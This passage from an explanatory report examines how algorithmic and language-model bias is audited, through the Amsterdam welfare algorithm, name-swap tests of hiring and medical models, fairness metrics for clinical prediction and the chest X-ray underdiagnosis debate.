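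Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the methods. Privacy law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so the journalists designed tests, the city ran them, and the journalists received only the totals. The journalists had to trust the city's numbers, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. The totals for the original model show how much the findings depend on the choice of measure.

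| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants by the first three measures and against Dutch applicants by the fourth. The city chose the second because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure is also practical, because the city could calculate it by checking only the flagged applications. But it makes the gap look smaller here than the false positive rate does. By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, but their false positive rate was 1.7 times as high. The two ratios differ because, in these data, a larger share of non-Dutch applications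 counted as worthy of investigation, which left a smaller share that could be flagged by mistake.

In 2022 the city ran the model on about a year's worth of recent applications, and staff rechecked the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few institutions do, and found that they wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than others.

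To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Suppose the data include 100 applicants from each group, and 60 of the non-Western and 40 of the Western applications are marked as worth investigating. If each of those 60 counts as 0.83 of a case and each of those 40 as 1.25, both groups have a weighted total of about 50 marked cases. The 40 unmarked non-Western applications then count as 1.25 each, and the 60 unmarked Western ones as 0.83. This makes the model less likely to associate features common among non-Western applicants with suspicious applications.

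On the same test data, the reweighted model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants, but other gaps grew. The reliability of flags differed more between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, as expected given the conflict between fairness measures. The gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked, also widened. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that correcting for nationality might still leave migrant women worse off.

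The Participation Council, an advisory group that included welfare recipients, called for an end to the project in March 2022. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In response, the city removed some features, including age, but continued the project. Before the pilot, the city stated in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive traits.

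In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check over several months. According to Lighthouse Reports, the bias had reversed. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. It also increased the number of investigations and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. The reversal is harder to explain than the extra investigations, which probably resulted from a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases were worthy of investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people.

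The city's account is more favorable. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a site that documents the project, the model appeared to perform better than the old method in the final evaluation, with fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports notes that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, leaving nothing to compare it with, so neither claim about performance is very secure.

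The bias results are fairly described as "inconclusive", given the size of the pilot. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were men and the model wrongly flagged 10% of them. A rate 22% higher for women would be 12.2%, which gives *z* = 1.4, well within the range of chance. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men, the same relative gap would give *z* = 2.1, but the city had also looked at several traits, which calls for a stricter threshold for significance.

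The project manager wanted another 12 months of testing, but the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot in November 2023 because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants. Applications went back to the caseworkers, whose own bias the city had measured but not corrected. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process and has postponed it several times.

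## Auditing by changing one trait and rerunning the case

The audits of pymetrics, DUO and Smart Check compared groups of real people, who differed in more than race or nationality. An auditor who can run a system at will can instead rerun each case with only the trait changed, which is called a counterfactual test. Both versions contain the same qualifications or symptoms, so these cannot explain a changed answer.

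### From employers to language models

Economists used this method on employers long before anyone used it on language models. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented résumés, randomly giving each a white-sounding or Black-sounding name. Employers called back about 9.7% of the applicants with white-sounding names and 6.5% of those with Black-sounding names.

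Experiments that send résumés to employers measure average differences, because an employer would notice two copies of the same résumé. They cannot show how a particular applicant would have fared under another name. A language model can start each session with no memory of the last, so an auditor can give it the same application twice, changing only the name.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models this way. They took about 6,000 real job postings, invented four candidates for each, and presented every candidate twice, once with a distinctively Black name and once with a distinctively white name. They asked each model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to offering the candidate a phone interview. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, the two versions got the same answer in 94% of the 24,024 pairs. In 953 pairs only the white-named version got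 a yes, and in 443 only the Black-named version did.

The *flip rate*, the share of pairs in which the answer changed, is (953 + 443) / 24,024 = 5.8%. The gap between the two groups' success rates is (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points. *McNemar's test* checks whether chance could explain the gap, using only the pairs that flipped. If *b* pairs flipped one way and *c* the other,

*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*).

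If the name made no difference, flips in each direction would be equally likely. Here *z* is 13.6, far above the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

### Counterfactual fairness

Researchers often describe such tests as checks of *counterfactual fairness*, but Matt Kusner and colleagues (2017), who introduced that term in a paper of the same name, meant something more demanding. A decision is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, including every effect that membership would have had on the rest of their record. To work this out, an auditor needs a *causal model*, a set of equations for how the trait affects the other features. The condition is

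P(D_{A←*a*} = 1 | X = *x*, A = *a*) = P(D_{A←*b*} = 1 | X = *x*, A = *a*),

where A is the trait, X the recorded features and D the decision. The subscript A←*b* means that the auditor sets the trait to *b* in the equations and recalculates everything that depends on it.

Suppose a bank lends to anyone with savings of at least $10,000, and in the causal model, past discrimination has lowered each Black applicant's savings by $4,000. The bank refuses a Black applicant who has $8,000. If an auditor changes only the race on the form, the savings stay at $8,000 and the bank refuses again, so it passes this test. But under the causal model, the same person would have had $12,000 if white and would have got the loan, so the bank fails counterfactual fairness. A second bank that added $4,000 to every Black applicant's savings before deciding would satisfy counterfactual fairness, but changing the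 race on the form would change some of its decisions.

The $4,000 figure depends on assumptions that data cannot fully check, because nobody can observe one person's savings after two different lives. Changing a word on a form requires no such assumptions, but it reveals less. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) accept this limit in *Instability Floors*, their audit of medical language models. Their method tests only whether a model's answer depends on the words that describe the patient.

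### Separating an effect from noise

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so they can give different answers to the same question. Bellibatlu and colleagues twice gave a model the same case, a patient with signs of heart damage. It recommended intensive care only once. If they had changed the patient's race between the two runs, the difference would have looked like bias.

Suppose a model recommends an action with probability *p*. Two identical runs disagree if the first says yes and the second no, or the reverse, which happens with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). Bellibatlu and colleagues call this rate the *instability floor*. If changing the trait moves the probability from *p* to *q*, the expected flip rate is

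*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = ½[2*p*(1 − *p*) + 2*q*(1 − *q*)] + (*q* − *p*)².

The first part is the average of the two floors, so the trait adds only the square of its effect. For example, suppose that changing the trait raises the chance of a recommendation from 30% to 40%. An auditor who runs 1,000 such cases should expect these results:

| Versions compared | Only the first run says yes | Only the second run says yes | Total flips |
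|---|---|---|---|
| Original and original | 210 | 210 | 420 |
| Changed and changed | 240 | 240 | 480 |
| Original and changed | 180 | 280 | 460 |

An increase of ten percentage points would matter to patients, but the resulting flip rate is 46%, only one point above the average floor of 45%. Chance alone could easily move the total by 30 flips, so the auditor would miss the effect from the flip rate alone. The effect shows in the direction of the flips. With 280 in one direction and 180 in the other, McNemar's test gives *z* = 4.7.

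If the auditor measures the floor only on the original version, the flip rate can fall below it even when the trait has a real effect. For example, if changing the trait raises the probability of a given decision from 70% to 80%, the expected flip rate is 38%, while two runs of the original version differ 42% of the time.

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured real floors by running 16 invented patients through their main model ten times each, without changing anything, and comparing six yes-or-no actions. The runs disagreed in 8.7% of comparisons. The rate was 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, although the model had no criteria for that second action and may have interpreted it differently each time. Across six models, the floors ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and neither size nor vendor predicted which models were steadier, so an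 auditor cannot use one system's floor for another.

The researchers' small pilot shows how easily noise could be mistaken for a finding. Across four patients and six actions, describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid changed 6 of 24 answers, while rerunning the original description changed 5. The team had also mistakenly reworded one prompt in the original version, so the pilot is not evidence for or against bias.

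Auditors can reduce the noise by setting the model's *temperature*, which controls how randomly it picks words, to zero. This eliminated disagreement in three of four models that the researchers ran on their own computer, but a model on an outside company's servers still disagreed with itself in 2.3% of comparisons. Changing the temperature also changes the system being tested. At temperature zero, a model should always give its more probable answer, so a trait that raises an answer's probability from 30% to 40% has no effect on the result, while one that raises it from 49% to 51% changes the result every time. Gao and colleagues tested at temperature zero, so the gaps they found may not match those of an employer who uses another setting. Taking a majority vote over five runs removed 39% of the main model's noise floor, but this also tests a different system unless the hospital uses the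 same voting method.

Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend that auditors rerun every version they compare, report the floor for each action separately, and test the direction of the flips at the settings the real system uses. A test of direction can miss bias when flips in opposite directions cancel out. This would happen with the résumé system described at the start, which penalized Black applicants for management jobs and favored them for warehouse jobs. To detect such bias, an auditor has to test the jobs separately or rerun each case many times.

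### Emergency patients with different labels

The largest medical study of this kind is *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025), by Mahmud Omar and colleagues. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the researchers gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each repeated with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The clinical details stayed the same while labels such as race, income, housing and sexual orientation changed.

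UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations for patients labeled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. They recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income patients. Prompting reduced the bias in 67% of GPT-4o's cases.

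Down To Earth's *Health AI tools suggest more tests to high-income individuals* says that the models recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients six to seven times as often as was clinically indicated. This widely reported figure compares the models with a clinical standard, so part of the excess could occur without any label. Suppose an assessment is appropriate for 5% of patients, and a model recommends it for 25% of unlabeled patients and 30% of labeled patients. The model recommends it for labeled patients six times as often as it should, but the label accounts for only 5 of the 25 excess percentage points.

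Later studies by some of the same researchers found that the direction of the effect can change with the medical complaint. Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, tested ten models on 100 patients with digestive problems. The odds of a mental health referral were 1.63 times as high for homeless Black patients as for patients with no label, and 1.5 times as high for Black transgender women. Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, tested 12 models on 100 patients with dizziness and ran every version ten times. The models made these referrals 9 percentage points less often for homeless Black patients than for unlabeled ones, and 12 points less often for Black transgender women. They also recommended brain scans slightly more often for low-income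 patients, whereas the earlier study by Omar and colleagues had found less testing for this group.

The two studies used different models as well as different complaints, so we cannot tell from them why the direction changed. Tessler and colleagues found that the gaps shrank when the case contained clearer diagnostic information. This makes sense if a model relies on the label mainly when the symptoms leave the answer unclear. It also suggests that auditors should include ambiguous cases, because an audit of only textbook cases could find little bias in a model that treats difficult cases very unequally.

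The pattern also extends beyond American categories. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, tested three Chinese models. The models recommended transfer to another hospital more often for patients who belonged to an ethnic minority, had a low income or lacked insurance, which could amount to refusing to treat them. In 11 of 19 cases, changing a trait also altered how highly the models ranked the right diagnosis, but only patients without insurance consistently fared worse.

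### Teams of models

Some developers have several copies of a model discuss a case before answering, hoping that individual mistakes will average out. *Disparity Laundering* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) tested whether bias averages out too. The researchers took 120 real emergency cases from a database of anonymized hospital records and wrote versions that differed only in the patient's stated race. Five copies of a model each answered alone, debated for two rounds, and passed their answers to a final step that made the team's decision. The researchers repeated this with five models and four team structures: each copy read all the others, read its neighbors in a ring, read only the one before it in a chain, or communicated through a central copy.

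Before any debate, switching the patient's race from white to Black changed the triage level, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5, in 6.2% to 10.6% of cases, depending on the model. Many of these changes may be noise, because the models ran with some randomness. But noise should not favor either group, and 99 of the 110 changes with Llama gave the Black version the more urgent level, as did 63 of 89 even in the most balanced model.

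The difference persisted in the teams' decisions. In all 20 combinations of model and team structure, the final decision was on average more urgent for the Black version, by 0.019 to 0.069 of a level. The largest gap equals moving about seven patients in 100 up by one level. The researchers ran each combination three times, and the average decision was more urgent for the Black version in 57 of the 60 runs, with no gap in the other three. The runs are not independent because they all used the same 120 cases, but the direction is hard to dismiss as chance. Wang and colleagues also argue that every model has a team structure that amplifies its bias. This is less convincing, because some of the increases are tiny, such as from 0.044 to 0.047.

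An audit of accuracy would probably have missed the problem. In every model, the average error against the hospital's recorded triage levels differed by at most 0.034 of a level between the Black and white versions. Reading the models' explanations would not have helped either. In a rerun with two models, the team's decision differed between versions in 62 pairs, and none of the 1,983 explanations behind those decisions mentioned race.

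The researchers then tried to remove the gap. Telling the final step to be fair changed the gap by at most about 0.02 of a level and did not consistently reduce it. Removing all mention of race from what the final step read worked no better, because the copies had already chosen their triage levels knowing the patient's race. Asking every copy to recognize and correct its own bias made the gap larger in 17 of the 20 combinations.

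The remedy that worked showed each of the five copies a different version of the patient: white, Black, Hispanic, Asian or with no stated race. When all the copies could read one another's answers, the gap between the copies that saw the Black and white patients fell by 67% to 94%. In the chain, where the five views were never combined, the gap grew in three of the five models. These figures measure disagreement within the team. The team's final decisions can no longer be compared between Black and white versions of a patient, because the team sees every version of every patient.

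Deleting a label, when possible, is a simpler solution. Wang and colleagues also removed race from the case before giving it to any copy, which guarantees a gap of zero, and accuracy barely changed. Their mixed team could be more useful when other details reveal race and deletion is not enough, but the experiment did not test that situation.

### Why hiring studies disagree

Hiring studies have found that some models favor white applicants and others Black applicants, and that some favor men and others women. Gao and colleagues' results suggest that the model's age matters. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored white names by 2.1 percentage points. Of the 13 newer models, nine favored Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear preference. GPT-3.5 Turbo also favored men by 1.9 points, while the newer models they tested for gender favored women or neither. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers'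 later training first reversed the bias and then began to remove it, since OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini showed no clear preference on either trait. But they tested only one model from 2023, so this is weak evidence about models of that generation.

Audit results also depend on the type of model. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) contrasts two earlier audits. Wilson and Caliskan examined models that convert text into numbers so that a program can rank résumés by their similarity to a job description. These models favored white-associated names in 85% of comparisons. An and colleagues had chatbot models score more than 360,000 résumés. Those models gave Black men lower scores but favored Black women, a pattern that an auditor could have largely missed by averaging over sex.

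The prompt can also change the result. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt contained realistic details about the employer. Interview rates were then up to 12 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates.

The order of the candidates can matter as much as their sex. For *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, a report for the Manhattan Institute think tank, Rozado (2026) had 20 models choose between a man and a woman for promotions, loans and other benefits. The models received every pair of documents twice, with the genders swapped the second time. They chose the woman 56.4% of the time and the first candidate listed 57.2% of the time. If an auditor always listed the man first, the preference for the first candidate could hide the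 preference for women.

The bias an audit finds depends on the kind of decision it tests. When the models Rozado tested had to choose someone for a layoff, an eviction or another bad outcome, they picked men only slightly more often (51.3%). Rozado also describes an earlier study in which models preferred women when choosing between two résumés but scored men and women nearly equally when rating one résumé at a time. A small preference can decide between two similar candidates without changing whether either would pass alone.

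Keita and colleagues found the opposite preference when they asked five models to estimate salaries. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 1.0% to 2.8%, whether it was told to act as an ordinary recruiter or as a senior expert with fairness training. This result need not contradict that of Gao and colleagues. Developers may have trained models not to disadvantage women in decisions such as whether to offer an interview, while a salary estimate is partly a prediction of what employers pay, and men still earn more than comparable women. However, if a company uses the estimate to make an offer, it helps to preserve the pay gap.

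Besides the name, the male and female résumés in this test differed in their descriptions, which used words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. The researchers separated the effect of the descriptions from that of gender in a smaller test with 300 résumés and four models, swapping the men's and women's descriptions. The male-coded words raised the salary estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, while a male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four. If the researchers had only changed everything together, they would have attributed the whole gap to gender, when much of it came from how the résumé described the person.

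### Whether outputs mirror social inequality

Bellibatlu and colleagues note that doctors have given Black patients less pain relief than white patients for equivalent pain. A model that copied past care should therefore treat Black patients as less urgent, but the models in *Disparity Laundering* treated them as more urgent. Many newer hiring models also favor the group that human employers disfavor. The direction of the bias in these models depends on how developers trained them and on the task, so their output does not simply mirror social inequality.

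Inequality may still be why race affects the answer at all. Developers who train a model not to disadvantage Black applicants are responding to discrimination, and they may overcorrect. A model may also have learned from medical texts that Black patients have worse outcomes, and so treat race as a warning sign. None of these studies tested which explanation is right. Indirect signals of race can also have the opposite effect from explicit ones. In the dialect study, models described Black people favorably but judged speakers of African American English harshly.

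A test that changes one trait also misses most of the ways inequality affects a decision. Suppose applicants from one group score ten points lower on average because they went to underfunded schools, and a model adds two points for a name associated with that group. Changing the names would show a two-point advantage for the group, while an outcome audit would show an eight-point disadvantage. Both results would be correct, because the first measures only the effect of the name on the score, while the second also includes the effects of everything that happened to the applicants before they applied.

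People may also disagree about whether more urgent care for Black patients is a harm. Wang and colleagues argue that it is, because care then depends on identity instead of need, emergency rooms have limited staff, and too much testing can injure patients. The models rated Black patients above their recorded level of urgency more often than white patients. But hospital staff assigned those levels, and if they underestimated Black patients' needs, some of the extra urgency would be a correction. The data cannot show whether they did, because the only standard is the hospital's own record. Even if they did, a label that raises urgency for every Black patient is a crude way to correct errors that affected only some of them.

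### What it means to change only race

In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination* (2019), the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann objects to the tests' assumption that race is a separate attribute, which can be changed while the rest of a person stays the same. Kohler-Hausmann argues that race is a social category, defined by the relationships and meanings that a society attaches to it. An experimenter who removes these is varying only a skin color or a name, but if they are kept, two people of different races are not otherwise the same. Deciding which differences in treatment are discrimination also requires a moral view of the category, which no experiment can supply.

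The résumés of Keita and colleagues show why it is hard to change only one trait. Each group's version had a name and affiliations typical of that group, and some versions added a language. An auditor who changes the name but keeps membership in a society for Black engineers creates an unusual white applicant. If the auditor changes the membership too, the résumés no longer list the same experience.

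Greiner and Rubin (2011) defend the experiments as measuring the effect of *perceived* race. A researcher cannot change an applicant's race but can change what an employer believes about it. Kohler-Hausmann replies that a name affects this belief only because of what race means in a given society, so researchers still need an account of race to decide which signals to change. Sen and Wasow offer another defense in *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (2016), which treats race as a collection of elements, such as name, dialect and neighborhood, some of which a researcher can vary separately.

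If two prompts to a language model differ only in a name, and the answers differ systematically, then the name caused the difference. An applicant who lost an interview that way has a complaint, whichever theory of race is correct. The objection weakens reassuring results more, because a model that ignores names might still react to a dialect, a college or a neighborhood, and nobody can list every element of race and test them all.

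Names also signal education, income and citizenship, so a model that favors Emily over Lakisha could be responding partly to class. Using many names prevents one unusual name from deciding the result. *Bias in the Tails* (2026), for example, uses 320 first names, 40 for each combination of race and sex, and treats them as signals rather than as facts about anyone's identity. But if the names common in one group generally suggest lower incomes, adding more of them does not separate race from class. A better check is to compare names that suggest the same race but different incomes. If the model treats these alike but still favors white names, class is an unlikely explanation. If class does explain the gap, Black applicants are still harmed more, but the remedy may be different.

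Stating race outright avoids the confusion with class, although few real applications do so. It also avoids a second problem, which is that a model may treat two versions equally only because it failed to detect the signal. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group that each résumé was meant to suggest. The models recognized nearly all the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but only 48% of the Native American and 8% of the white ones, mostly because they answered that they could not tell.

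In medicine, the changed trait is sometimes a good reason to change the answer. A doctor may order a pregnancy test before scanning a woman with abdominal pain, but not before scanning a man. Bai, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases*, had GPT-4 write 9,600 nursing plans for a distressed heart patient and found that plans for older patients were 1.62 times as likely to include family support. They list this among the model's biases, but an older patient may well need more help at home. Similarly, a homeless patient may need a hospital bed when someone with the same symptoms and a home to recover in does not.

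Auditors can deal with this by deciding in advance which differences are medically defensible. Wang and colleagues tested sex only on cases where it should not matter. For each trait and decision, Bellibatlu and colleagues list the direction of any difference a doctor could justify, and they exclude those pairs from claims of bias. They also plan to have clinicians define a range of acceptable actions for each patient, so an audit can distinguish a change within that range from a medical error. Those ranges come from published guidelines, which reflect the same health system whose inequalities the audit is meant to find. If a model undertreats every patient equally, changing the trait does not change its decisions, so its flip rate is zero.

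## Measuring fairness in clinical prediction models

Researchers compare a model's accuracy across groups to find out whether it works equally well for real patients of different races. Changing the race on a patient's record can show only whether the model reacts to race. Most of these accuracy comparisons concern *clinical prediction models*, which estimate the chance that a patient has a disease now or will have some outcome later, such as a hospital admission in the next year.

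Suppose a model finds 90% of the ill patients in one group and 75% in another. It may do worse on the second group because its developers had few examples from that group. But patients in that group may also have milder disease, which would be harder for any test to detect, or doctors may have recorded their illnesses less accurately. If the study included only a few ill patients from that group, the gap may be due to chance. Each explanation calls for a different response: respectively, more training data, a better test, corrected labels or a larger study.

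In *Fairboard*, Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models that outline brain tumors on scans from 648 patients. Differences between patients explained more of the variation in accuracy than differences between models did. The type and grade of the tumor and the extent of surgery predicted accuracy better than the model's design did. Most of these models would probably perform unequally on two groups of patients with different mixes of tumors. The demographic information needed to check for unequal performance is often missing. Ruffle and colleagues cite an analysis of 691 medical devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, in which 95.5% lacked any demographic information about the patients used to evaluate them.

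### Choosing a metric

*Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 42 studies and found 63 fairness metrics. Only 19 of them were designed for health care, and only one measures clinical utility, meaning whether decisions based on the model do patients more good than harm.

Matos and colleagues first ask whether the recorded outcomes are an acceptable standard. A biopsy reliably shows whether a man has prostate cancer, so an auditor can reasonably compare how well a model predicts biopsy results in each group. Of the 63 metrics, 48 make this kind of comparison. If the recorded outcomes reflect unequal access to care, as medical costs and diagnoses often do, the reviewers favor the other 15, which ignore outcomes and compare only the model's scores or flags.

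Metrics that ignore the labels can also mislead. Matos and colleagues suggest that such a metric might have exposed the biased care management score earlier, but the simplest one, a comparison of selection rates, would have suggested that the score favored Black patients. Black patients made up about 12% of the patients in the study by Obermeyer's team and 17.7% of those the score automatically selected. The team found the bias only when it took illness into account.

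*Conditional statistical parity* can take illness into account because it requires equal selection rates across groups among patients who share a legitimate factor, such as their number of other illnesses. It is one of the few metrics the reviewers recommend.

| What an auditor compares between groups | Verdict of Matos and colleagues |
|---|---|
| AUC, or how well the model ranks patients with the outcome above those without it | Recommended alongside a check of calibration |
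| Selection rates among patients who share a legitimate factor | Recommended if the factor should not interact with the protected trait |
| Net benefit, which weighs correct flags against false alarms | Recommended if there is a clear clinical rationale |
| Calibration | Use with caution, with a calibration plot for each group |
| Sensitivity and false positive rate | Use with caution, and report them together |
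| Selection rates among all patients | Use with caution |
| Equalized odds as a single number | Inadvisable |
| Overall accuracy | Inadvisable |

Matos and colleagues reject overall accuracy partly because it weights a missed cancer and a false alarm equally. Equalized odds, when reduced to one number, does not show which of the two error rates differs between groups. Matos and colleagues are also wary of any metric that needs a threshold, since researchers often choose the threshold arbitrarily.

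*AI without representation is just inequity at scale* criticizes AUC for summarizing all possible thresholds when doctors act at only one. If a model halves every score in one group, the ranking within that group stays the same, and so does its AUC, but a patient with a true risk of 15% now scores 7.5% and falls below a 10% threshold. A calibration check would catch this, so the advice to report both AUC and calibration is sound. The paper's verdicts on these metrics are expert judgments, because few researchers have tested how the metrics behave on medical data.

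### Why the best possible model performs unequally

Even accurate labels and unlimited data would not make a model perform equally well for every group. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that the best possible model, which gives each patient exactly the risk that their features imply, will usually perform differently across groups when the groups themselves differ. The paper describes four simple ways this can happen.

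- *Covariate shift*: the groups have different features, but the same features imply the same risk, so P(Y | X) does not depend on A. In Dutch general practice records, Parsons, Girwar and colleagues (2026), in *Refocusing algorithmic fairness on feature-level bias*, found that patients of Dutch origin were older and had more recorded diagnoses than patients with a non-Western migration background.
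- *Outcome shift*: the same features imply different risks. In the same records, a cancer diagnosis predicted hospital admission more strongly for non-Western patients, possibly because doctors had found their cancers later.
- *Label shift*: the disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both, so P(X | Y) does not depend on A. Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people, an example from Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*. This is a label shift if the disease changes a brain scan in the same way at every age.
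- *Presentation shift*: the disease looks different in each group. Jones and colleagues give the example of breast cancer, which appears differently in men and women because their breast tissue differs in density.

Real groups usually differ in several of these ways at once. The Dutch records contain both covariate and outcome shift, and breast cancer in men is much rarer than in women and also looks different.

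A covariate shift alone can produce a large gap. Suppose that in every group, patients with a certain warning sign have a 40% risk of a disease and everyone else has a 5% risk. The model estimates these risks correctly and flags anyone whose risk is above 10%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the warning sign | 500 | 200 |
| Patients without it | 500 | 800 |
| Ill patients | 225 | 120 |
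| Ill patients flagged | 200 | 80 |
| Sensitivity | 89% | 67% |
| False positive rate | 39% | 14% |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 40% |

The problem of infra-marginality also arises here. The model misses a third of the ill patients in group B and a ninth of those in group A, even though it treats all patients with the same sign alike.

Pfohl and colleagues propose *weighted evaluation* to test whether a difference like this explains a gap in sensitivity. The auditor weights each of the 2,000 patients by the chance that someone with the same features belongs to group B. That chance is 200/700 for a patient with the warning sign and 800/1,300 for one without. The weighted patients have group B's mix of features, and the model's sensitivity among them is 67%, the same as in group B, so the difference in mix explains the whole gap. If sensitivity in group B had been 50%, 17 points would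 have remained unexplained.

The variable an auditor should balance depends on the type of shift. Balancing features works for a covariate shift. Balancing disease status works for a label shift, provided the model does not use the patient's group. Neither is enough for an outcome or presentation shift.

A poor model can also pass, for example by ignoring the warning sign and flagging patients at random. Its weighted and actual results would still match, because it would treat patients with the same features alike. A gap explained by the mix of patients may also still have an unjust cause, as with the blood test described earlier.

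Weighted evaluation also assumes that the records represent the patients the hospital will treat. If a patient's chance of entering the records depends only on features and group, and the model uses both, the best possible model still works for everyone. That model can fail if the chance also depends on illness. In one simulation by Pfohl and colleagues, healthy people from both groups had an 80% chance of entering the data, while ill people had a 50% chance in one group and a 25% chance in the other.

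If the true risk is 20% in both groups, then for every 1,000 people in each group, the data include 640 healthy people, plus 100 ill people from the first group and 50 from the second. The model learns a risk of 14% for the first group and 7% for the second. Both scores are perfectly calibrated in the data, and reweighting cannot reveal the error because it only changes how much each included person counts.

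Developers may need to respond differently to the same type of shift. Jones and colleagues compare the Alzheimer's example with a skin lesion model trained on patients from dermatology clinics. If racial groups have unequal access to those clinics, the disease may appear more common in one group than it really is. Both datasets show different disease rates between groups, but preventing the model from using group membership could correct the skin model, while it would make the Alzheimer's model worse by removing a real risk factor. Jones and colleagues suggest asking whether the link between group and disease would remain in a setting without bias, which requires medical knowledge that the data do not contain.

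### The chest X-ray dispute

A well-known study of chest X-rays shows how hard these causes are to separate in practice. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three public collections totaling 707,626 images and measured how often the models labeled an ill patient "no finding", meaning no disease.

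Only one dataset, from a Boston hospital, included patients' race and insurance. In that dataset, the models missed illness more often in women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. They also missed it more often in Hispanic women than in white women. In a dataset from a research hospital that selects patients for its studies, the models missed illness more often in men and in patients over 80, though few patients in the dataset were that old.

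The groups with more missed illness generally had fewer false alarms. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues concluded that the models were biased toward labelling these patients healthy, rather than simply being less accurate for them.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis by machine learning*, reply that different rates of disease would produce the same pattern. In one dataset, 21% of Black women under 40 had the label "no finding", compared with 9% of those over 40. A model fitted to such data will give younger women higher scores for "no finding". If the same threshold is used for everyone, the model will miss more illness among younger women and raise fewer false alarms.

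They also object that the test labels came from the same records as the training labels. As with arrest records, a model that copied the mistakes in those labels would look accurate, and a model that found illness the doctors had overlooked would seem to raise false alarms. The study therefore could not measure how much illness the models really missed.

The result is still meaningful, since the models missed illness that radiologists had reported. But software had extracted the labels from the radiologists' reports, and it made mistakes. Bernhardt and colleagues argue that the remedy depends on the cause, without claiming that the models were fair. A different threshold can correct for different disease rates, while mislabeled images need new labels.

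Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already argued that rates of missed illness should be equal across groups even if disease rates differ. If a model misses a patient's illness because people like her are usually healthy, she still goes without treatment. Their argument is about what patients are owed, so findings about disease rates cannot refute it.

*Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports similar gaps in a newer kind of model, which learns from images and text together. In the Boston data, the model's rate of missed illness differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether fairness carries over to new hospitals, using six chest X-ray collections from around the world. Corrections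 that closed gaps in the original data could fail elsewhere, so a hospital cannot rely on a developer's fairness results from another site.

### Small groups and wide margins

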